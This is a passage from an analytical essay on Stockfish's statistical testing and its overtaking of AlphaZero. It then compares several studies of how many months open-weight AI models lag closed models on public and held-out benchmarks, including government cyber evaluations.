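The change passes if this reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. The number 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05. With these limits, the risk of passing a change that has only the smaller gain, or of failing one that has the larger, is about 5 percent.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes two refinements. The programs play each opening twice, with colors reversed, and Fishtest scores the two games together. An opening that favors White then helps both programs equally and adds less noise. Fishtest also states gains in "normalized Elo", which divides the average winning margin by how much the results vary. In these units, the ratio after *N* games is approximately

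LLR ≈ *N* · (*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>) · (*x* − (*g*<sub>0</sub> + *g*<sub>1</sub>)/2) / 347²

where *x* is the measured gain, *g*<sub>0</sub> and *g*<sub>1</sub> are the two hypothetical gains, and 347 converts the units. The ratio rises as long as the measured gain is more than halfway from the smaller hypothesis to the larger.

A change that the project accepted on 19 April 2026 shows the test at work. Stockfish searches less deeply into moves that seem unpromising, and one of the things it considers is how well a move has done earlier in the search. The program divided that record by a constant to decide how much depth to cut. A contributor called FauziAkram replaced the constant with a list of values, one for each depth. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026) gives the results:

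| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Gain in ordinary Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short games | 677,344 | 175,301 | 174,041 | 328,002 | 0.6 |
| Long games | 46,470 | 11,988 | 11,651 | 22,831 | 2.5 |
| Very long games | 58,986 | 15,120 | 14,947 | 28,919 | 1.0 |

In the short games, the new version won only 1,260 more than it lost, a score of 50.09 percent. Its normalized gain was 1.264, so the ratio comes to

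677,344 × 2 × (1.264 − 1) / 347² ≈ 2.97

which is just above the limit. The test needed so many games because the measured gain was barely over the halfway mark of 1. In the long games the normalized gain was 5.3, well above the halfway mark of 1.5, and a fifteenth as many games were enough. The last test had looser limits and checked only that the change did no harm when the programs had more time.

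A short game takes one processor core about half a minute and a long one three minutes, going by figures in Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*. The first two tests therefore used about 8,000 core-hours, or eleven months on a single core. In 2019 a volunteer, Bojun Guo, connected a whole data center, and Fishtest peaked at 17,466 cores, enough to finish both tests in about half an hour. Because strangers own the machines, Fishtest also runs a statistical check for any whose results differ too much from the others'.

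The changes that pass typically seem to gain one to three points. Another change, from May 2025, gained 3.4 points over 31,648 short games and 1.2 over 177,720 long ones, according to the log in the Open Chess forum's thread *Stockfish*. Even these figures are probably too high, because a change that gets lucky in its test games is more likely to pass. The estimates for individual changes therefore usually add up to more than the total improvement the project later measures.

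### Progress from version 8 to version 19

AlphaZero's published matches were mainly against Stockfish 8. To compare later releases with that version, the Stockfish project played versions 7 to 15 against each other, giving each side 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. The ranges below cover three collections of openings.

| Version | Year | Elo points above version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2018 | 40–50 |
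| 10 | 2018 | 96–114 |
| 11 | 2020 | 120–145 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | 2020 | 294–361 |
| 13 | 2021 | 359–439 |
| 14 (first with the large Leela collection) | 2021 | 426–514 |
| 15 | 2022 | 468–564 |

The developers then reported gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, up to 46 each for versions 17 and 18, and up to 44 for version 19, which appeared in September 2026. Adding these gains to the table puts version 19 about 650 to 750 points above version 8.

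That total applies only to fast games between versions of the same program. When the project compared versions 14 and 17 with 60 seconds per side, version 17 led by 164 points in games from lopsided openings but by only 72 in games from more balanced ones. Strong engines draw most balanced games, which makes the better engine's lead look smaller. In a match like DeepMind's, with three hours per side, version 19 would lead version 8 by much less than 650 points.

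The project also measured how much more time version 14 needed to play as well as version 17. In 10-second games, it needed about six times as long. In 60-second games, it was still weaker with eight times as long, and the developers estimated that it would need sixteen times. The versions came out about three years apart, so in that period better methods improved play as much as a computer six to sixteen times as fast would have.

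Faster hardware helped too. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second in DeepMind's first match. Eight years later, version 18 can examine over 500 million on the best machines, about seven times as many. In an older experiment with 60-second games, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, or about 73 for each doubling. But extra speed helps less as games get longer. Running on eight threads instead of one added 327 points in 10-second games and 179 in 60-second games. Better methods therefore seem to account for most of the improvement since 2017. The effects of hardware and methods can't be separated completely, because the network gains more on processors that can handle many numbers at once.

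### Where this leaves AlphaZero

Stockfish and AlphaZero have not played each other since DeepMind's matches, and ratings can't replace a new match because the two programs run on such different hardware. There is no agreed way to decide how many processor cores equal a TPU, and doubling either side's hardware could change the result by tens of rating points.

The indirect evidence still strongly favors Stockfish. Its early gains were about as large in longer games. In Stockfish's tests, the two steps from version 8 to version 10 added up to 129 points in 10-second games and 134 in 60-second games. Both totals are well above AlphaZero's 52-point lead, although gains against older versions of Stockfish don't guarantee equal gains against a very different program.

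Leela is the closest available substitute for AlphaZero, since it uses the same method and runs on specialised chips. It beat Stockfish 52.5 to 47.5 in the TCEC final of early 2020. Stockfish has won every TCEC championship since, including a 2022 final against Leela by 58.5 to 41.5. Today's Stockfish would beat the AlphaZero of 2018 on the hardware DeepMind used, unless Leela is still weaker than that AlphaZero, which seems very unlikely after years of further training. Stockfish probably overtook AlphaZero between late 2018 and the end of 2020.

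### The licence and Fat Fritz 2

Stockfish's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone use, change or sell the program. But anyone who distributes a modified version must make its source code available on the same terms, so that others can use the improvements.

In February 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling an engine called Fat Fritz 2 for about €100. It was Stockfish with a different neural network and few other changes. Stockfish's developers complained that ChessBase had not made this clear to customers or respected customers' right to the source code. They told the company it had lost its licence and sued it in Munich that July. ChessBase had already recalled the Fat Fritz 2 DVD. Under a settlement in November 2022, it agreed to stop distributing Stockfish's code for a year and to appoint someone to oversee its compliance with free-software licences.

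The licence requires people to share their changes only if they distribute the program, so a company that improved Stockfish and sold analysis from its own servers could keep the improvements private. The terms for Stockfish's networks are looser. Contributors who upload one to Fishtest waive their rights in it, so anyone can reuse it without sharing anything in return. The licence protected the shared code, but it could not have forced DeepMind to share AlphaZero, which contained none of that code.

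### The conditions behind the catch-up

Leela and Stockfish caught up by different routes, and together they relied on six conditions:

1. *A published method.* Leela could not have started when it did without DeepMind's papers. Stockfish depended on them less, but the shogi programmers had published their network too.
2. *Free practice data.* Engines generate their own games, so nobody had to buy data or pay people to label it.
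3. *Donated computing.* Volunteers' machines could play training and test games separately, without fast connections between them.
4. *A cheap, exact test.* A game can take less than a minute and its result is beyond dispute, so developers could find improvements of a point or two and keep them.
5. *A stronger system's outputs to learn from.* Leela's evaluations were free to download in enormous numbers. AlphaZero's were not, so another open project had to supply them.
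6. *A rival that had stopped.* Stockfish gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021 by its developers' measure. At that rate it could overcome a fixed lead of 52 or even 100 points within a year or two, but if AlphaZero had improved equally fast, Stockfish would have stayed behind.

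## How many months open-weight models trail on public benchmarks

Closed AI models, unlike AlphaZero, keep improving, so researchers have to keep measuring how far open-weight models trail them. Recent estimates of the average lag on public benchmarks mostly fall between three and six months, and the best open-weight models have been only two or three months behind at release.

### How to compute a lag

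Chess engines can play each other, but AI models are usually compared on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. To find an open-weight model's lag, take its score *S* and the date *D* on which its weights became public. Then look back through the closed models for the earliest date *T* on which one of them had scored at least *S*:

lag = *D* − *T*

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this formula to 324 open models. An example from *How far behind are open models?* shows how it works. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to reach certain scores on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to reach them, so the lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

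The formula compares an open model with the first closed model to reach the same level, which may be well below the level of the best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the formula gives that as the lag. But by the time GLM-5.2 scored 51, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to match that.

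The answer also depends on the day. An open model's score stays the same after release while the calendar moves on, so its lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. If a new open leader appears every *R* days and is *L* days behind when it comes out, the lag climbs from *L* to *L* + *R* and then drops back. Its average is

*L* + *R*/2

By June 2026, yaroslavvb had counted 23 open models that beat every earlier open model, or roughly one every seven weeks since 2023. The lag grows between these releases, so averaging it over all days should give a figure three or four weeks longer than averaging over release days. This difference in method explains some of the disagreement between published figures.

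### Putting different tests on one scale

When the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer distinguish between them, and whoever compiles an index has to replace that benchmark with a harder one. Index scores then fall even as models improve. The newsletter writer datamager noticed that the top score on the Intelligence Index was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later.

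Designers of school examinations solved this problem long ago with a technique called item response theory. It estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of everyone who took it at the same time, from all the available results. In its standard form, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *a* is 0.1, a model 8 points weaker scores 31 percent. Two models can have places on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models took both sets of tests.

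*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method makes no assumption about how fast AI improves, so the trend over time comes from the scores. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* also uses item response theory, for a scale called the Progress Index. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average of whichever tests are current.

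### Epoch AI's four months, or six

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score by that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

Epoch used a resampling technique called the bootstrap to decide whether one model was significantly better than another. It drew scores at random from all its benchmark results, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appeared several times and others not at all. It then recalculated the index from this sample and repeated the process many times, which gave every model a slightly different score each time. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of repetitions, Epoch counted the open model as having plausibly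 caught up.

This rule is generous because an open model can lose in 95 percent of the repetitions and still count as matching the closed one. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It scores 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, the lag on 1 March 2026 is counted from GPT-5's release and is 206 days. If the difference from GPT-5 is small enough to be chance but the difference from Gemini 3 Pro is not, the lag under the generous rule is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release and is 103 days.

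Six months seems closer to what most people mean by reaching the same level. Epoch also found that open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. It compared this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't release all their best models.

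Epoch AI calculated its earlier figure of three months differently. In October 2025, it plotted the best open score and the best closed score over time, and measured how many months apart the two lines were at each level of capability since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The newer figure of four months is well inside that range, so the two studies are not good evidence that the gap has grown.

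The lag also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no gap for a few weeks.

As of late November 2026, the May study was the latest general estimate on Epoch AI's list. Two narrower studies since then found longer lags, about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity.

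In a newer general estimate, from September 2026, Mozilla put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla also estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. These estimates imply that the best closed models can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> = 1.74 times as long as the best open models can.

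Mozilla also estimated that the figure for open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the estimate may rest on few tests of open models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025.

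According to Mozilla, the gap on Epoch's index was 5 points on 1 September, compared with the average of 8 earlier in the year. That reading covers a single day soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when one would expect a narrow gap. It fits Mozilla's other result fairly well, since Epoch AI found when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length.

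### The newest releases

The most recent measurements are Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. Raschka used the Progress Index and the simple look-back rule to measure how far each open-weight model trailed on the day its weights came out and on 3 December.

| Open-weight model | Score | Weights released | Closed model that had reached this score | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
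| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 4 November | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 1 December | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Claude Fable 5.2 was the best closed model, with a score of 368. Kimi's lag grew by 29 days over 29 days because no better open model appeared. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi, so someone who could not use a Chinese model would face a lag of six months instead of three.

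Raschka also gives the lag at release for some earlier models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is the shortest of these, but it is only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's more than two years earlier. These are selected well-known releases, so they can't establish a trend, but they give little sign that the lag is shrinking steadily toward zero.

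*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag on 17 benchmarks separately instead of using a combined index. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and further behind on the private ones.

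This method has its own bias, which may make the measured lag somewhat too long. The first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually include more of them than open models.

### Three eras and a halving

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reached a more dramatic result. They divided the history of language models into three eras and tested the models of each era on four benchmarks suited to it. The benchmarks for the first era, from 2022 to 2024, covered school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge. Those for the second, which began with o1-preview, covered competition mathematics and specialist questions. Those for the current era covered long tasks such as software engineering and web research. They set the best result in each era to 100 and averaged the four scores.

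The table shows how long open models took to match each era's first closed model and how often closed models came out. Cloutier and colleagues found that the catch-up time halved from era to era. The first catch-up time starts in March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time to match | Average time between closed releases | Time to match, in closed releases |
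|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed when measured by the number of closed releases. The last column is only a rough guide, because some releases are bigger advances than others.

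The catch-up time can also halve while the average lag stays the same, because the catch-up time covers only one closed model per era. Suppose each era has three closed models, and open models match them after 16, 1 and 1 months in the first era, 8, 5 and 5 in the second, and 4, 7 and 7 in the third. The time for the first model halves twice, but the average is six months in every era. Open models can match the later closed models very quickly because one strong open release can pass several closed models at once. This is easiest when the closed models are similar in capability, as they were in the first era, when OpenAI followed GPT-4 mainly with cheaper and faster versions.

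The halving is less certain than it looks, because three eras provide only two steps and both depend on when an open model counts as having caught up. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, the original DeepSeek R1 was still 12.1 points short in January 2025, so they dated the catch-up to the May version. By the threshold method, several of o1-preview's scores were matched in January, after 4.3 months, and Raschka's 130 days for R1 is the same interval. With 4.3 months in place of 8.5, the sequence becomes 17, 4.3 and 4.8, which is one large fall and then no further progress.

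The last step is also sensitive to which model marks the start of the era. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 17 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and it did better on the same tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the test scores.

### The forecast for 3 December

In a June post for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin forecast that the gap would close on 3 December 2026, which provides a rare test of a trend line. The line came from a chart circulating on Twitter that applied the look-back rule to the Intelligence Index, on which the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. To have no lag on Raschka's index on 3 December, an open model would have needed to match Claude Fable 5.2, which was 31 points above Kimi.

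The post's title presents the date as a prediction, but Dborin doubted it in the text, pointing out that the chart used a single measure. He repeated the calculation for 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes and averaged the results. The average lag was nearly constant at just under five months for the whole period.

Much of the apparent progress came from programming. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures grew moderately. That fall alone would lower the average lag across all 18 measures by about 0.75 months. For the average to stay flat, the lag on the other 17 must have risen by a mean of about 0.8 months.

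The weighting may explain why the headline index gave such a different result. In the version introduced that June, coding made up 24 percent of the Intelligence Index and tasks for AI agents another 34 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Dborin's average weighted its 18 measures equally. If open-weight developers had concentrated on coding and agents, that would have raised their models' scores more on the headline index than in Dborin's average.

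Raschka's measurement isn't a strict test of the forecast, because it comes from a different index. A strict test is no longer possible, because by November Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised every test that was in the Intelligence Index in June. But the forecast's line reaches zero on one index and misses by three months on another from the same firm, so it was not a reliable guide to open models in general.

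The steep fall at the end of the original chart already looked odd in June, when the post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart using Epoch's index. Part of the difference between the two charts may have come from missing data, because GLM-5.2, the newest open leader, had no score on Epoch's index yet.

The trend in the lag also depends on the starting point. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, but V3 matched a closed model that was almost ten months old, while R1 matched one that was about four months old. Measured from V3, the lag has therefore shrunk, but it can appear to have grown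 when measured from R1.

### The same models on different indices

All these studies find that open-weight models are now behind, and none puts the average lag in 2026 on public tests above six months. They differ more over individual models. In three cases, two sources measured the same thing and got quite different answers:

| Measurement | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of Llama 3.1 at release | none (Epoch AI) | 2.3 months (Raschka) |
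| Time for open models to match o1-preview | 4.3 months (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8.5 months (Cloutier and colleagues) |
| Time for open models to match GPT-5 | about 5 months (datamager) | 8.4 months (Epoch AI's scores) |

Kimi K3 is another example: it beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests but scored below it on the Progress Index.

Using a different index can change a model's estimated lag by two to four months, and Epoch's average lag is two months longer under its stricter rule. These differences are about as large as the lag itself, so a drop in the estimate from five months to three is weak evidence that open models are catching up unless the index, the rule and the choice of dates have all stayed the same.

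## What the public benchmarks leave out

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, including the companies whose models are tested on it. The questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can train the model on similar questions to raise its score. In both cases, the score rises more than the model's ability does. This can happen with closed models too, so it makes the measured lag too short only if it happens more with open-weight models.

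### Tests that developers have not seen

A held-out test avoids most of this problem because the people who run it keep the questions private. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, about twice their lag on the public ones.

The authors run one of the private tests, WeirdML, which gives a model unusual machine-learning problems that it is unlikely to have seen before. The model has to write Python code to solve them, and the best of its five tries in each run counts. An earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), reported results on 19 such problems. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, they still had not matched the gains from it and the reasoning models that followed. On public tests,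 open models caught up with o1-preview in 4.3 or 8.5 months, depending on who measured.

Some features of the private tests probably make the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's servers, and instead rent the model from another company that promises not to store anything. If that company has set the model up badly, the score drops, and a small drop is hard to notice. Closed developers have also had an advantage on some tests that count as private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests pass through closed developers' own services whenever someone tests their models.

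The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private, so part of the difference between public and private results may be due to their subjects.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, runs the weights itself, so it avoids the problem of badly configured rented models. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and performed about as well as GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

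CAISI combined the results with a simple form of item response theory, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its scale works like Elo, so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, V4 Pro's expected success rate is therefore

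1 / (1 + 10<sup>460/400</sup>) = 0.066

or about 7 percent. For a task that Opus 4.6 (999 points) would solve half the time, the figure is 24 percent.

Two software engineering tests show where the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from. In SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, a model must fix reported faults in well-known programs. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, it must rewrite a program in another language. The table combines the May results with those in CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

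| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on PortBench, the held-out one. The wider gap doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek trained for the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has almost exactly the same drop in score. Opus 4.8 loses 26 points between the tests, while GPT-5.5 loses 3. PortBench may be harder in a way that separates strong models from weaker ones, whatever they trained on. The public test would then understate the gap even if nobody had trained for it.

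Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's cyber test, whose problems are public. It scored 32 percent, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek chose which results to report and did not include this test. By contrast, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on the three mathematics tests, which left little room for any model to do better.

CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2 was closer to the public estimates. CAISI found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, much as Cloutier and colleagues had found with public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

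CAISI is not a neutral party, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department and part of its job is to work with leading American AI developers. When it evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, it announced that they had "shortcomings and risks", including possible risks to national security. Outsiders cannot check PortBench. CAISI says it fixed its choice of subjects in advance, but that choice can still favour one side.

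CAISI also appears to have tested the models carefully. It reproduced the Chinese developers' own scores on public tests to make sure the models were running properly. For mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The eight-month figure deserves some weight, but it comes from one model, V4 Pro, and the newer GLM-5.2 did better.

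### Different lags in different fields

Governments have measured the lag most closely in cyber security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks that each need a particular skill, and on long exercises that require a model to plan and carry out many steps in a simulated computer network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

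| Study | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026, long exercise | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

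AISI's range leaves out V4 Pro's worst result, which was on the long exercise. V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at such work even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag there must have been longer than seven months. AISI regards the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a skill or because it lost track of a long plan, though either failure is a problem for someone who wants to hand a long project to a model.

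On the short tasks, the lag seems to have shrunk since 2025. AISI thinks its testing slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best performance from each one. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, and tokens from open models are cheaper. One full attempt at the long exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a user could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would narrow the gap on tasks where success is easy to recognise, unless V4 Pro got stuck at the same step every time.

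Epoch AI's longer lag in October does not prove that the gap had widened again. Epoch used different tests, and when closed models make a sudden jump, a small difference in an open model's score can change its lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in February and 130 in April. An open model that scores 99 in August has a lag of at least six months. If it scores 101 instead, the lag is four months, because the April model was the first closed model to reach that score.

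The gap between open and closed models can differ by several months from one subject to another, which a single average hides. In September, Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of people's progress with three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. That is much longer than the one or two months that Dborin found for coding on public tests in June.

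### When the clock starts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and at first gave it only to selected organisations. An index of publicly available models would therefore leave it out, even though the model was about seven months ahead of the trend on the combined cyber scale in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

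Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. It held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as its example.

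| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, Mythos Preview announced | 14 August, GLM-5.3 released | 4.2 months |
| 7 April, Mythos Preview announced | 28 August, GLM-5.3's weights published | 4.7 months |
| about 9 June, Claude Fable 5 released | 28 August, GLM-5.3's weights published | 2.6 months |

The last row assumes that Fable 5 was the first generally available model to match Mythos Preview, and takes its release date from Raschka's figures. Counting only generally available models cuts the lag almost in half. The lag could also be measured from before 7 April, since Anthropic must have had a working model before it announced one. If Anthropic had already been using Mythos Preview internally for two months, GLM-5.3's weights came out 6.7 months after that use began. Z.ai also had its own model before August, but the public release date is what matters to everyone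 who has to download an open-weight model.

All of these figures are too short if GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview without matching it. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses the more cautious "nears". Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months could fit either reading. Mythos Preview was 6.3 months old when Epoch published its result on 16 October, so the estimate fits a match if Epoch counted up to that day. If Epoch counted to GLM-5.3's release, the model had only matched closed models from January or February. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, and its report criticised Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, which is a stronger complaint if the model is very capable.

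Still, the result is surprisingly good for the open models. An open model trailing the old trend by four to seven months should have needed 11 to 14 months to match a model seven months ahead of that trend. GLM-5.3 at least came close in five months.

Leaving out a withheld model matters more in some subjects than in others. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored only 2 points more than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public the same month, so omitting Mythos Preview makes almost no difference. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57 percent and GPT-5.5 a score of 41 percent. CAISI obtained these scores with some of the closed models' safeguards switched off, and the versions on sale refuse part of this work. For an ordinary customer, the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models is therefore smaller than the scores imply.

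### What a month is worth

The same lag in months is a larger gap in ability when closed models are improving faster. If open models are *L* months behind, and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *T* months, the best closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>

Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these estimates mean the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the closed model completes half of all tasks that take a person 20 hours, the open model completes half of those that take about eleven and a half hours. With the nine-month lag typical of private tests, the factor would be 3.1 and the open model would complete half of the tasks that take about six and a half hours.

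Because the factor depends on both the lag in months and the doubling time, open models can get closer in months without getting closer in capability. The middle of AISI's range for cyber security fell from 8 months to 5.5, a drop of about 30 percent. If closed models' doubling time for cyber security fell by the same percentage, open models are as far behind in capability as they were in 2025. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models "but the months are denser now", and made the same point about AISI's figures.

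The factor compares the lengths of tasks that open and closed models complete half the time, and most employers would want a higher success rate. Even if the factor stays constant, the difference in hours grows as the models improve, and a customer may care about that difference. With a factor of 1.74, it is about 3.4 hours when the closed model's limit is 8 hours and 17 hours when the limit is 40.

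### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days assessments of it varied widely. Axios claimed in a headline that China had erased America's lead in AI, which Mowshowitz traced to a single leaderboard, Arena. Moonshot itself said that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Jack Clark, who as a co-founder of Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor, thought in *Import AI 465* that it typically matched those two models or came behind them, and that Chinese companies were starting to close the gap. But he also noticed some brittleness, and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks at the expense of its performance elsewhere.

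Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the leading closed models, with six as his best guess. He had several reasons to discount its scores. Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, and at that setting the model typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol did on similar tests. Mythos Preview was already more than three months old and seemed clearly stronger than Kimi K3. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index placed Kimi K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and exactly on the trend for Chinese models.

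He also collected other people's judgments. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, found that in coding sessions it was about as good as the best public models of the first quarter, which would put it three and a half to six and a half months behind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated about eight months, because he thought its pre-training was only about halfway between that of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the pre-training was further behind than the post-training. Raschka's index gave 95 days at release, less than any of these estimates.

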